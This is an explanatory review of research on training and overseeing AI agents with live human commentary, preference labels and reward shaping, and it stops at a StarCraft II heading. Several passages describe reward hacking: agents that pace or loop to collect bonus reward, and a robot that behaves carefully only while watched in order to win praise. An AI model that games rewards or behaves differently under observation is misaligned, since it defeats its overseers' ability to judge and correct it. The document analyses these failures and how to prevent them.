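# Live human commentary as a training and oversight signal for AI agents

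## What is live commentary, and how can an agent learn from it?

Live commentary is what people say or type while an agent or a person performs a task. An agent is any program that chooses its own actions, such as a robot controller, a game-playing system or an assistant that clicks through websites for its user. People already give live commentary in driving lessons and sports broadcasts. Researchers want to use this kind of commentary to train agents and to oversee them while they work.

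Suppose a household robot is carrying a full cup of tea from the counter to the table. Over about ten seconds, a person watching it says: "It's got the cup. Now it's turning. Slow down. Left, go round the chair. Oh, that was careless. Better."

A person watching an agent carry a cup might make descriptive remarks about what is happening ("It's got the cup", "now it's turning"), directive remarks about what to do ("Slow down", "left, go round the chair"), or evaluative remarks about how good or bad something was ("That was careless", "better"). If the person carries the cup themselves and keeps talking, they can also give reasons for their choices that nobody watching from across the room could supply, such as "The handle's hot, so I'll hold it by the rim."

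### What the kinds of remark tell an agent

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) sorts the messages people send when teaching each other into similar types. The study paired 104 human teachers with 104 human learners in a small computer game. The learner steered a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes without knowing what each was worth, and the teacher, who did know, sent chat messages. An automatic classifier found evaluative messages in 63% of rounds, descriptive ones in 34% and directives in only 6%. The researchers think directives were rare because spelling out the best route was harder than naming the desirable objects. Directives may well be more common in tasks where the next move is easy to name, such as steering round a chair.

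Researchers use "descriptive" for different things. In the shape-collecting game it covered messages such as "I think Yellow is bad", which describe what the teacher values. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 papers, also uses "describe" for general rules, such as that a wooden surface needs a special cleaner. *GameCommBench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a collection of commentary on board games, sports and esports, applies the word to reports of what is happening in the game. This narrower sense suits live commentary better, and under it "I think Yellow is bad" is an evaluative remark about a whole class of objects.

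Sorting remarks by kind matters because each kind teaches something different. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) simulated a speaker advising a mushroom forager. The speaker could tell the forager which mushroom to take or say how valuable a feature such as the colour blue was. Instructions earned more when the forager had a single choice to make, but information about features overtook them as the number of choices made without further advice grew. Similarly, "Left, go round the chair" gets one cup safely past one chair, while "keep well away from furniture when the cup is full" would help on many later trips. A remark like "It's got the cup", which gives neither a move nor a value, can label a stretch of video and so help a system divide a long task into steps.

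### Who speaks, when, and what the words become

An observer, such as a broadcaster at a chess match, comments on another person's or agent's behaviour. A coach is an observer who also aims to change what the agent does next. A performer comments on a task while doing it, sometimes using the think-aloud procedure, which involves saying thoughts as they occur.

A remark counts as live only if the speaker makes it before the episode ends. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. Feedback in the shape-collecting game was not live, because learners had eight seconds to act and teachers typed only afterwards, with no time limit. *Teachable Reinforcement Learning via Advice Distillation* (Watkins, Darrell and colleagues, 2021) describes training in which a coach can either advise the agent as it moves or annotate a finished run, which spares the coach from having to keep up. Recorded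 live commentary falls between the two, because the speaker comments under time pressure and without knowing the outcome, but no agent can act on the comments until later.

An agent can then learn from the words in several ways. A program might turn "that was careless" into a reward of −1 and attach it to the last second or two of motion. "Left" might serve as a correction that makes the robot swerve at once and adds the better path to its training data. The performer's sentence about the hot handle might become a training example that teaches a system to produce the thought first and then the grip.

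In each case, something has to interpret the remark. Metz and colleagues describe the general problem as translating raw input into a target, which is the behaviour the feedback is about, and a value. The translation is trivial for a slider or a button, but with speech a model must often infer both the target and the value. If "that was careless" comes in the eighth second, it may refer to the brush with the chair in the seventh, or to the fast turn in the fifth that made the brush unavoidable. Working out which earlier action a reward or remark refers to is called credit assignment.

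### How agents learn without commentary

A policy is the rule or network an agent uses to choose its next action from what it observes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat set to 70°F, whose policy could be to switch the heater on whenever the room is colder. A robot's policy is usually a neural network that takes in camera images and outputs movements.

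A reward is the number that training tries to maximize. Lambert's thermostat earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives its reward and adjusts its policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The thermostat starts by switching the heater on and off at random and settles on a sensible rule after many attempts. Learning this way works badly when rewards are rare. A robot that earns 1 only for a full cup on the table may spill many cups before its first success, and as Watkins and colleagues point out, a reward of 0 doesn't indicate what the robot should have done differently.

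Imitation learning replaces the reward with a demonstration. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) contrasts a human expert who rewards or punishes the agent's behaviour with one who shows it how to do the task. The simplest version is behaviour cloning. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes it, the developer collects expert demonstrations, chooses a form for the policy, defines a measure of the gap between the policy's actions and the expert's, and trains the policy to shrink that gap. The weakness of this method appears once the robot acts alone. A slightly misaligned grasp, for example, can lead it into a situation that no demonstration covered (*Physical AI*, 2026). A coach who speaks up at that moment could give guidance on the states that the demonstrations missed.

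Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already has broad abilities, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. It can use imitation or reinforcement. Lambert gives the example of a language model that has learned only to continue text and may respond to a question with more questions. After fine-tuning on examples of questions with answers, it responds with an answer. When developers fine-tune by reinforcement, they commonly add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, so that training for reward doesn't damage the model's existing abilities.

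### How preference labels train a reward model

For many tasks, nobody can write down a good reward. The usual remedy is to have an annotator compare two answers, or two clips of behaviour, and pick the better one. That choice is called a preference label. *RENEW* (2026), which cites 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues for the method, also allows a tie. A reward model then learns from many labels to predict the reward a person would give.

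The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) applies it to clips by adding up the predicted rewards of all the steps in each one. Write R(A) and R(B) for the two totals. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

Suppose a person compares two three-step clips of the robot with the cup. The reward model gives the steps of clip A rewards of 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0, a total of 2. In clip B the robot brushes the chair at the second step, and the rewards are 0.2, −0.2 and 1.0, a total of 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that the person will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Training minimises a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's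 choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. Adding 10 to both totals would not change the probability or the penalties because, as Lambert notes, only the difference between scores matters.

A comparison label doesn't show which step made one clip worse. If the person picks A, the penalty raises the reward of every step in clip A equally and lowers the reward of every step in clip B by the same amount. The reward model needs many other pairs to learn that brushing a chair in the second step was the problem, whereas an observer who said "careless" as it happened would have identified the step, at least roughly. A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, and Metz and colleagues consider such comparisons a very limited way for people to give feedback.

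Labels are convenient because they need almost no interpretation, they fit a well-tested formula, and the finished reward model can score new behaviour with no person present. But Lambert lists several biases that pass from annotators into models, including a preference for long answers and for agreement with the user's opinions. Commentary therefore has to compete with a method that works but has known faults, and their prices are a separate question.

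### Feedback that resembles live commentary

Button-press feedback is given in real time, like live commentary, but it contains no words. In the real-time method that *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) builds on, an observer watches the agent and continuously rates it between −1 and 1. The system adds these ratings to the task's own reward and stores them to train a reward model that takes over when the observer leaves. The agent can learn from a rating of −0.8 that something went badly, but it can't learn from the number alone what the problem was.

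Speech carries more information than a button press, even when the vocabulary is just as small. In *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning*, Knierim, Mitra and colleagues (2024) asked 14 teachers to watch an agent cross a grid and say only "yes" or "no". Thirteen of the 14 differed significantly in loudness between the two words, with "no" louder. Loudness is part of prosody, which is how a person says something rather than what they say. The result is evidence about how people speak, but it doesn't show how much an agent would learn from prosody, because a hidden participant was steering the supposed agent.

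Critiques written after the episode also use words, often better chosen than those in live commentary. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) tracks the feedback that a language model received while training on negotiation dialogues. Early feedback was about repeatedly rejecting low offers and using dismissive language. Later feedback was about finer faults, such as the lack of a clean closing offer. That last fault is hard to see until the conversation is over, so a critic is better placed to notice it than a live commentator, and also has more time to think. But a critique comes too late to prevent mistakes in the episode it describes, and success with considered criticism is weak evidence that hurried, half-finished remarks would work as well.

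A model can also generate commentary. Zheng and colleagues tested six models on chess, Go, soccer, basketball and the video game League of Legends, and found that live observation was one of the models' main weaknesses. In the sample they used to check their scoring, only about 23% of the events the models described matched a reference list drawn from human commentary, and the models covered about 32% of that list. The measure is harsh because a model can lose marks for describing a true event that the human commentator skipped. The test used GPT-5.4 and other models that newer releases have since replaced, with their reasoning modes switched off or set to the minimum.

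AI-generated feedback can still help researchers study how agents use commentary. *RoboThink* (2026) had an AI agent give a robot's policy written feedback about its motion. Adding this feedback to the policy's instructions made performance worse when the policy had not been trained to use it. After that training, the same feedback raised the success rate from 0.09 to 0.87 in one test condition and from 0.42 to 0.84 in another. Advice may therefore hurt a robot's performance if the robot has not learned to use it. How often a person would give advice as accurate as the AI agent's is a separate question.

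### Four tests for a remark

The first question about any commentary is how much information it adds. "Left, go round the chair" names an action that the robot was not taking, which no reward can do. "Better" conveys little more than a button press would, apart from the speaker's tone.

Delay limits what live commentary can prevent. If a person takes one second to notice a chair in a robot's path and speak, a robot moving at half a metre per second travels another half metre in that time. The warning may then be too late to prevent the collision, but it can still train the policy if the system matches it to the moment it refers to.

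Commentary is trustworthy if it matches what happened and what the speaker wants. Knierim and colleagues found that their teachers, taken together, said "yes" more often than "no", so a system that takes praise at face value may overrate the agent. Silence is also hard to interpret. Metz and colleagues note that it can be taken as agreement when commenting is optional, but an observer who says nothing for five seconds may have looked away.

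Resistance to gaming concerns whether an agent that has trained on the remarks for a long time learns to win approving commentary without doing the task as wanted. If "better" earns a reward, the robot might learn to carry tea well, but it might also learn to move slowly and smoothly while someone is watching, with the cup half empty so that nothing spills.

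## How are remarks turned into rewards?

### A price list for words

The simplest way to turn speech into reward is to assign words numerical values. Knierim and colleagues describe a system of this kind that Tenorio-Gonzalez and colleagues built in 2010. A person spoke while a robot carried out its task, and the system compared the words with a vocabulary of 250, in which "excellent" scored +50 and "terrible" −50.

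The robot learned from these numbers with SARSA, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates how much reward each action leads to in each situation. After every action, SARSA moves the estimate for that action part of the way towards what happened. If the estimate for turning left at the chair starts at 0 and each update covers a tenth of the gap, one "excellent" raises it to about 5.

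Fixed word scores work on live commentary and need no training data, but they ignore everything in a remark except the listed words. "Not terrible" subtracts 50 from the robot's reward unless somebody writes a rule for "not". "Excellent" adds the same reward whether the person admired the turn or the steady grip, and the turn gets the credit either way.

### When extra reward changes the goal

Even if a system interprets "excellent" correctly, simply adding it to the task's own reward can do harm. Adding reward along the way to speed up learning is called reward shaping, and careless shaping can change which policy is best.

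Suppose the robot carrying the tea is three steps from the table. Delivering the cup gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. An observer says "better" whenever the robot steps towards the table, and each "better" adds a reward of 0.2. Later rewards count for slightly less because a discount factor, written γ, multiplies a reward by 0.99 for every step the robot has to wait for it. Walking straight to the table gives a total reward of about 1.57. But if the robot keeps stepping forward and back forever, it receives 0.2 on every second step, for a total of about 10. The best policy is therefore to pace forever and never deliver the tea. A real observer would soon stop saying "better", but a reward model trained on their earlier remarks might keep rewarding each step forward.

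Randløv and Alstrøm reported a real case in 1998. They gave an agent extra reward while it learned to ride a bicycle towards a goal, and it rode in a loop to collect the extra reward again and again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures like this to the form of the extra reward, and found a form that avoids them. The designer first chooses a potential, Φ(s), which is a number for how promising each state s is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it then receives the extra reward

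F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to γ^T Φ(final state) − Φ(first state), because the intermediate terms cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(first state). This depends only on where the agent started, so it can't make one policy look better than another.

In the tea example, the potential could be −0.2 times the number of steps left to the table. The first step forward then adds 0.204 to the reward, and stepping back again subtracts 0.194. Walking straight to the table and pacing back and forth forever both add 0.6 in the long run, but only the direct walk earns the reward for delivery, so delivering the tea is the best policy again.

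In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), a model that reads images and text supplies the potential. The paper points out that the best policies stay the same even if the potential is wrong or changes during training. A bad potential can still slow learning. The form of the added reward matters more than the potential's accuracy. Ng and colleagues proved that any other form may lead to a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task.

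Ordinary commentary doesn't have this form. An observer who says "better" when the robot steps forward may say nothing when it steps back, and "better" often describes the movement rather than how promising the new state is. A system could use remarks to estimate how promising each state is (its potential) and then reward the agent by the difference in potential between states. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of rewards that change during training, still lists as unresolved the question of how fast such a signal can change before learning becomes unstable.

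The protection becomes a drawback when a remark is about something the task's reward leaves out. Suppose the observer says "careless" because the robot is scraping the floor, but the reward depends only on the tea. Potential-based shaping is designed to leave the original goal alone, so it can't make scraping the floor a worse choice in the long run. It suits commentary that helps an agent reach a goal somebody has already written down. If the commentary is supposed to tell the agent what the goal is, the reward has to come from the remarks themselves.

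### Working out what a remark praises

Sumers and colleagues built their reward in that way, by treating each message in the shape-collecting game as a measurement of the teacher's preferences.

The method describes behaviour by its features, such as how many pink squares the robot collected. Each feature has an unknown worth, or weight, and the list of weights is w. A program reads two things from each remark: a sentiment score ζ, which is positive for praise and negative for criticism, and a list f of how much the remark concerns each feature. The two are linked by a linear regression:

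ζ = f · w + noise

The product f · w is the sum of each feature's share of the remark multiplied by that feature's weight. The learner initially treats every weight as probably between −10 and 10, with 0 the most likely value, and updates its estimates after each remark.

The list f depends on the kind of remark. "Good job" refers to what the robot has just done, so f contains the features of the objects it collected. For "Top left would have been better", f contains the features of the objects in that corner. For "Yellow is bad", f contains the features named in the remark. The program scales each list so that its entries add up to 1.

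Suppose there are three features: pink squares, blue circles and yellow triangles. The robot collects one pink square and one yellow triangle, and the teacher says "decent", which scores +2. The list f is (½, 0, ½). The remark doesn't show which object earned the praise, so the learner credits both equally, and its estimates become 1.9 for pink squares, 0 for blue circles and 1.9 for yellow triangles.

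The teacher then says "yellow triangles are bad", which scores −6, with f = (0, 0, 1). The estimates become 9.0, 0 and −5.7. Pink squares rise from 1.9 to 9.0 although the teacher didn't mention them, because if a collection with a bad triangle in it was still decent, the square must have been very good. These estimates are the weights that minimize

2(2 − f₁ · w)² + 2(−6 − f₂ · w)² + (w₁² + w₂² + w₃²)/25

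where f₁ and f₂ belong to the two remarks. The first two terms penalize weights that don't explain the remarks, and the last penalizes extreme weights. The numbers 2 and 25 come from the noise level and starting assumptions that the researchers used. A price list would have credited both objects for "decent" and had no way to correct the mistake later.

Sumers and colleagues called the learner that uses only this calculation "literal", and it has trouble with remarks that don't express sentiment. A teacher who types "pink circles" usually means that pink circles are good, but the words score 0, so the formula counts them as evidence that pink circles are worth nothing. The "pragmatic" learner also treats a neutral mention as praise and lowers the weights of features the teacher didn't mention, on the assumption that teachers talk about what matters. Lowering those weights can make the estimates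 worse. In the example, it would reduce the estimate for pink squares just after the regression had correctly raised it.

The researchers recruited 148 new people and paired each with one of three artificial learners. Averaged over ten rounds, the pragmatic learner scored 42.8% of the best possible result, the literal learner 34.7%, and a small neural network trained to predict the weights directly from messages and behaviour 35.0%. Human learners in the original experiment scored 44.3%, but they could see their score after each round and the artificial learners could not. Two simple assumptions about conversation brought the pragmatic learner close to human performance, in a game with few features and predictable words for describing them.

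In a separate test, the researchers gave the learners random samples of recorded messages, one type at a time. The pragmatic learner scored 58.2% with messages about features, 50.4% with praise and criticism of what the robot had done, and 31.7% with messages about what it should have done. The neural network did much better with messages from many teachers than from just one, which suggests that individual ways of talking made learning harder. It also misread critical remarks about features, such as "yellow is bad", because its training data contained few of them.

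These teachers wrote between rounds, so the experiment is evidence about interpreting remarks, not about keeping up with a moving agent. It also used features that the researchers listed in advance. If a teacher cares about something that isn't on the list, the regression can only attribute the remark to features that are.

### Learning from plain descriptions

Descriptive remarks contain no sentiment for the regression to use, but they can still teach an agent what words mean. In *Interactive Learning from Activity Description*, Nguyen, Misra and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such descriptions without any reward, using a procedure they call ILIAD.

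An agent in a simulated house might receive the request "Enter the house and go left". At first it doesn't understand the words and ends up somewhere else. The teacher then describes the route it took: "Walk through the living room and turn left". The agent stores the route as a training example, with the description as its instruction. The example is correct even though the agent failed to follow the original request. After many such examples, the agent can combine what it has learned about "turn left" and "living room" to follow new requests.

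This only works if the agent's attempts resemble things a person might ask for. A description of aimless wandering is of little use because nobody will request it. The researchers therefore mixed the agent's own attempts with attempts from a second policy, which had learned what plausible routes look like, and relied on the second policy less as training went on. Without the second policy, the agent learned almost nothing.

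The method was tested on navigation and on word editing, where the agent had to write a short piece of code to carry out an instruction such as "replace all n with c". Rewards came only at the end of each attempt. The table gives success rates on new examples.

| Training signal | Navigation | Word editing |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 31.9% | 89.0% |
| Demonstrations | 32.0% | 93.0% |
| Reward for success or failure | 20.5% | 0% |
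| Reward for closeness to the goal | 11.3% | 0% |

Nguyen and colleagues trained an agent using descriptions of its attempts, each given after the attempt had finished. The descriptions came from a simulated teacher, a model trained on instructions that people had written. The agent learned nearly as much from descriptions as from demonstrations, and the teacher didn't need to know how to control the agent or write code. But the agent needed about 406,000 descriptions to reach a 30% success rate in navigation, compared with 45,000 demonstrations. At ten seconds per description, that is over 1,100 hours of talking, more than a person could realistically give. The experiment is evidence that descriptions contain enough information to learn from. An agent that starts with some knowledge of language would presumably need far fewer of them.

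A description can also be true but misleading. If the agent changes "embolden" to "emboldec", the teacher might say "replace the last letter with c", although the agent's code replaced every n with c. The agent would then learn the wrong meaning for those words. Nguyen and colleagues addressed this by showing the teacher several edited words at once. If the teacher also sees "now" changed to "cow", only the correct description fits both edits.

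Descriptions can also produce a reward indirectly, by teaching a system to recognize success. In *Reward Learning from Narrated Demonstrations*, Tung, Harley and Fragkiadaki (2018) recorded people who wore head-mounted cameras and microphones and narrated their actions as they performed them, with sentences such as "I am placing the cup on the opening of the bottle". This was live commentary, though more careful than most people would give, since the performers spoke and gestured for a learner's benefit. Speech recognition transcribed the words, and the researchers corrected its few mistakes by hand.

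Each sentence corresponds to a stretch of video during which it becomes true. The researchers used these stretches to train a visual detector, which finds the two objects named in the sentence and scores how well their positions match the words. Training pushes the score of the last few frames above the score of the first few. Because the same objects, such as a cup and a bottle, appear in both sets of frames, the detector can't succeed just by recognizing them and has to learn the relation between them.

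A detector trained on ordinary labelled photographs averaged 51% accuracy on simulated images that tested "in", "behind", "left" and "right". About ten minutes of narrated video raised this to 92%. The researchers then used the detector to reward a simulated robot arm for putting objects into containers. The arm received a reward when the detector classified the picture as matching the instruction, and extra reward for getting closer to an arrangement that the detector had scored highly.

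A policy that received the objects' positions as input succeeded in 88% of trials when trained on the detector's reward and 96% when trained on the simulator's true reward. With new objects, the figures were 50% and 78%. Although the detector was right about 95% of the time on this kind of task, its errors still lowered the policy's success rate considerably, especially with new objects. The narration supplied the goal, but the policy was rewarded whenever the detector judged that goal to be met, even if the detector was wrong.

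### What loudness and pitch add

Knierim and colleagues let teachers say only "yes" and "no", and wanted to know whether the teachers' tone also showed how good or bad a move was.

The agent in their game had to bring a nut to a squirrel while avoiding three bombs, and moved one square every 1.25 seconds. The researchers measured the quality of each move by its advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

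Here Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and plays perfectly afterwards, and V(s) is the expected total reward if it plays perfectly from s onward. The best move has an advantage of 0, and every worse move has a negative advantage. The agent lost one point with each step, so a step in the wrong direction that it then had to undo had an advantage of roughly −2.

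The researchers gave the loudness of each "yes" a positive sign and the loudness of each "no" a negative sign, then compared these numbers with the advantage of the move. They did the same for energy, a related measure that gives more weight to the loudest moments. If teachers shout "no" at the worst mistakes, both measures should rise and fall with the advantage. For each measure, only three of the 14 teachers showed a significant correlation, and one of the three was negative, at −0.25. The significant positive correlations were weak, at 0.15 to 0.25, and the group as a whole showed no significant correlation. Pitch gave a significant result for one teacher, and the length and repetition of the words gave none.

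This is weak evidence that loudness measures how bad a mistake is, even though nearly all the teachers said "no" more loudly than "yes". The positive results are also weaker than they look, because the signed numbers depend on which word the teacher said as well as how loudly. A teacher who said "yes" and "no" at the right moments in a flat voice could still produce a positive correlation.

Knierim and colleagues also tested whether tone helps an agent learn. They used TAMER, a method from 2009 that learns to predict a teacher's feedback and then chooses the action with the best predicted feedback. The agent learned from recordings of four teachers, so the teachers couldn't respond to what it did. Adding tone led to significantly more correct actions for three of the four teachers, but the average improvement was not significant.

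In a second study, one person played three Atari games for ten minutes each and said "yes" or "no" while playing. A higher-pitched "yes" tended to go with larger gains in the game and a higher-pitched "no" with larger losses, although the pattern was not significant in Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers then added the speech to a method that learns a reward by comparing better and worse stretches of play. They trained it to give similar rewards to moments when the player had used the same word at a similar pitch. The average score rose from 414 to 663 in Ms. Pac-Man, from 679 to 704 in Seaquest and from 1,235 to 1,781 in Space Invaders. But the study compared an agent trained without speech to one trained with both words and pitch, so the words alone may account for the gain. One player's habits may also be easier to learn than those of 14 different teachers.

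Tone is probably most useful for making small adjustments to the reward, once the system has heard how each speaker normally talks. A general rule that a louder "no" means a bigger penalty would have been wrong for most of these teachers.

### Language models as interpreters

Sumers and colleagues needed a trained classifier, a sentiment program and hand-written lists of colour words to interpret messages about a few shapes. A language model can now do all of this from a written prompt. In *QuickLAP* (2025), Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues used one to interpret what people said while correcting a semi-autonomous car in a simulator with a steering wheel.

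A push on the wheel is precise but ambiguous. If a driver steers away from some traffic cones and this also takes the car further from a puddle, the car can't tell which one the driver cares about. "Stay away from the cones!" settles the matter, but doesn't say how far away to stay. QuickLAP asks the language model for three things: which features the remark is about, how much the weight of each should change, and how confident the model is in each change. It then combines these with the physical correction. For each feature, the weight moves by

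d = (c + m/u) / (1/p + 1/u)

where c is how much the correction changed the feature, m is the change that the language model suggests, u is the uncertainty of that suggestion, and p is how freely the weight can move. If the remark is about the feature, p is large, and otherwise it is very small.

Suppose the correction raises the distance from both the cones and the puddle by 0.5. If the driver said nothing and p were 1 for both, each weight would rise by 0.5. Suppose instead that the driver mentions the cones, and the model outputs a suggested change of 2 with an uncertainty of 0.25. The weight for cones then rises by (0.5 + 8)/(1 + 4), or 1.7. For the puddle, p drops to 0.01 and the model outputs no suggestion, so the weight rises by only 0.005. If the driver had only shouted "Stay away!", the model might have marked both features and output a smaller, less certain change, so the steering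 correction would have affected the weights more.

Abi Nader and colleagues found that interpreting a person's words and physical corrections together reduced the error in the learned reward by more than 70% in simulated driving and robot manipulation, compared with both physical corrections alone and a simpler way of combining the two. Of the conversions covered here, this method is closest to what a coach does in practice, because the words and the correction arrive together and each helps to explain the other.

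QuickLAP still needs a list of features to choose from. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which uses remarks to change that list. If a user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model can add the distance from the laptop as a feature, broaden it to cover all electronics, and remove features that no longer matter, such as the distance from a wooden bowl. The robot then learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each feature.

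How the system asks for these changes makes a large difference. In seven simulated navigation tests, scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), FLEX got between 0.91 and 1.00 by asking the model about each kind of change separately. Asking the same model for a complete new list at once got between 0.64 and 0.99, and the lowest score came from one of the simplest tests. Both methods used GPT-4o, which is now old, so newer models may be more consistent.

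FLEX's other errors come from how it interprets what people say. The language model fills gaps in a remark with common sense, which works for widely shared preferences but fails for personal or unusual ones. If a user wants the coffee kept away from the laptop but doesn't mind it near an old phone, the robot may avoid both. FLEX also ignores how much a person wants something, so it learns from "stay *even further* away from the laptop" only that the laptop matters. Twelve people tested the system with typed corrections, but the researchers assigned their preferences, so the study couldn't show how often FLEX misinterprets people's own preferences.

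Some systems go further and have a language model write the reward as computer code, which brings back the problem of the robot that paces up and down with the tea. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that these rewards usually don't have the potential-based form, so they may change which policy is best. A bonus that the agent can collect at every step is especially risky, since it may reward the agent for taking longer or putting off the end of the task. If the model supplies only the potential, as in the vision-language system, its mistakes can waste training time but can't change which policy is best.

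Every method that reduces a remark to a number loses detail, as button-press feedback does. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) argues that agents built on language models should train on the words themselves, since these models already understand much of what people mean. This is harder for a robot controller that can't process language, because it still needs remarks converted into numbers or movements.

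## Can an agent learn a game from its commentators?

People have written and recorded huge amounts of game commentary, often tied to a particular move or moment. A computer can replay the game to reconstruct what the commentator was looking at. This makes games convenient for testing whether an agent can learn from commentary, but the results depend heavily on what commentators choose to talk about.

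### What commentators talk about

For *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games* (2018), Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues collected comments on about 298,000 chess moves from GameKnot, a website where players annotate their own games. Two people sorted 1,000 comments into six types, and classifiers then sorted the rest.

| Type of comment | Example | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
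| Description of the move | "An attack on the queen" | 31.4% |
| Quality of the move | "A rook blunder." | 8.0% |
| Comparison with other moves | "I figured I better move my knight" | 3.7% |
| Plan or reason | "Trying to force a way to eliminate d5" | 31.2% |
| State of the game | "the game I should have lost turned around" | 12.6% |
| General remarks | "Protect Calvin, Hobbs" | 29.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a sentence can have several types. For example, *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games* counts "Threatening mate with Qxh2" as both a description and a judgement of quality in its appendix. The shares are approximate because the classifiers were right about 90% of the time for quality but only 65% for plans and reasons.

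The chess players judged the move in only 8% of their sentences. Evaluative remarks were much more common in the shape-collecting game, probably because its teachers wanted a learner to score points, while the chess players were explaining a game to readers. An agent that can use only praise and criticism would have to ignore more than 90% of what the chess players wrote.

The mix also depends on the game. Zheng and colleagues divided commentary on five games into description, analysis and background. Analysis was most prominent in chess and Go, description dominated in soccer and basketball, and League of Legends had a more even mixture. Soccer commentary might therefore teach an agent more about recognizing a tackle or a pass than about judging whether the pass was wise. Only part of the analysis evaluates play, because it also includes predictions and guesses about a player's intentions.

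Zheng and colleagues also used a language model to check the human analysis against the game. About 78% of the claims and the logical links between them passed. Some of the failures may be the model's mistakes, since its judgments on links matched those of human annotators only 81% of the time.

### Choosing chess moves that people would praise

In *SentiMATE*, Kamlish, Chocron and McCarthy (2019) built a chess program that learned from written comments which moves are good. They started with about 300,000 comments from GameKnot and added more from six other websites.

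The researchers first had to find the comments that judged a move. The classifier from the earlier chess study left them with only about 1,000 usable comments, so they labelled 2,700 comments by hand and trained a new filter with a looser definition of move quality. In a test on 300 other comments, the filter correctly identified 96.3% of those about move quality and 84% of the rest.

A second classifier then labelled each remaining comment as praise or criticism. Ordinary sentiment programs do this badly for chess because they tend to score phrases like "an attack on the queen" as negative. The researchers trained their own on 2,090 labelled moves, and it classified 91.4% of 233 test comments correctly. It handled double negatives but made errors on rare words, classifying "an atrocious display" and "feckless move" as weak praise.

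This produced about 15,000 moves labelled good or bad. The researchers trained a neural network to predict each move's label from the board before and after it. The finished program needs no commentary. It plays the legal move with the highest predicted chance of being good, which is in effect the move an annotator would be most likely to praise.

SentiMATE won 81 of 100 games against an opponent that moved at random. It also won two games, one as White and one as Black, against a version of DeepChess, a program that learned from the results of past games to compare positions.

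These results are weak evidence of skill. A random player often gives pieces away, so a beginner who captures whatever is undefended should beat it easily. DeepChess could look only one move ahead, and since neither program's play involved chance, the two games were the only ones they could ever play against each other. SentiMATE also had difficulty delivering checkmate, so the researchers stopped each game after 40 moves and gave the win to whichever side had the better position according to Stockfish, a very strong chess engine.

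The experiment also doesn't show how much the comments contributed. It would be useful to train the same network on the same 15,000 moves with labels from Stockfish, and again with the original labels shuffled. If the network trained on shuffled labels also beat a random player, the comments would have contributed little to the result.

### Do textbooks agree with a chess engine?

Chess textbooks should be a better source than forum comments, because strong players write them to teach. *Learning to Play Chess from Textbooks (LEAP)* (Alrdahi and Batista-Navarro, 2023) labelled 1,164 sentences from Edward Lasker's *Chess Strategy* by whether each discussed a move and, if so, whether it presented the move as good, bad or neutral. The best model's F1 score, which counts both missed cases and false alarms, was 68% for predicting the second label.

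LEAP tested whether a model could understand the author's opinion, not whether that opinion was right. Even this was difficult without the board position. Some sentences praise a move without naming it, such as one about Black having enough protection "with his Knight and Bishop". Others discuss both players' moves, so the same event can be good for one player and bad for the other.

The follow-up study, *Aspect-based Sentiment Evaluation of Chess Moves (ASSESS)* (Alrdahi and Batista-Navarro, 2024), did use an engine. It labelled individual moves within a sentence. For example, one sentence says that White usually plays Nf3 first and not c4 at once, so Nf3 gets a positive label and c4 a negative one. But the sentence only advises White to delay c4, while the negative label marks c4 as a bad move.

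The researchers compared the model's labels for a 10% sample with Stockfish's estimates of whether each move would lead to a win, a draw or a loss. Stockfish predicted a win more often than a loss for moves labelled positive, but it predicted a draw for most moves in both the positive and negative groups. The researchers concluded that a textbook's wording can help predict how effective a move is, but these results support at most a loose connection between the two.

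The comparison was also poorly suited to the question. If White is a queen ahead, a careless move may still lead to a win, and the best move in a hopeless position still leads to a loss. A fairer test would measure how much worse each move is than the best one available, as Knierim and colleagues did when they measured the advantage of each "yes" and "no" in the squirrel game.

Recent chess systems use engines to judge moves and commentary for other purposes. In *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used positions analysed by Stockfish to train language models to choose moves. They used human annotations only to teach the models to write commentary, and discarded annotations that contradicted the engine. Adding exercises that can be marked automatically using the rules of chess, such as predicting the board after a move,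 raised one model's accuracy at finding the best move from 20.6% to 22.6%.

*Exploring Collaboration between a language and a non-language agent* (2026) describes a similar division. The model earns a reward of 1 for choosing the engine's top-ranked move, 0.5 for the second and 0.25 for the third, while human annotations serve as examples for written comments. *UniMaia* (2026) presents a chess policy that users can steer in ordinary language, but the policy's training data came from game records, player ratings and the names of openings. There is little reason to learn a move's grade from forum users' comments when an engine can grade any move far more reliably.

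### StarCraft II and five written commands

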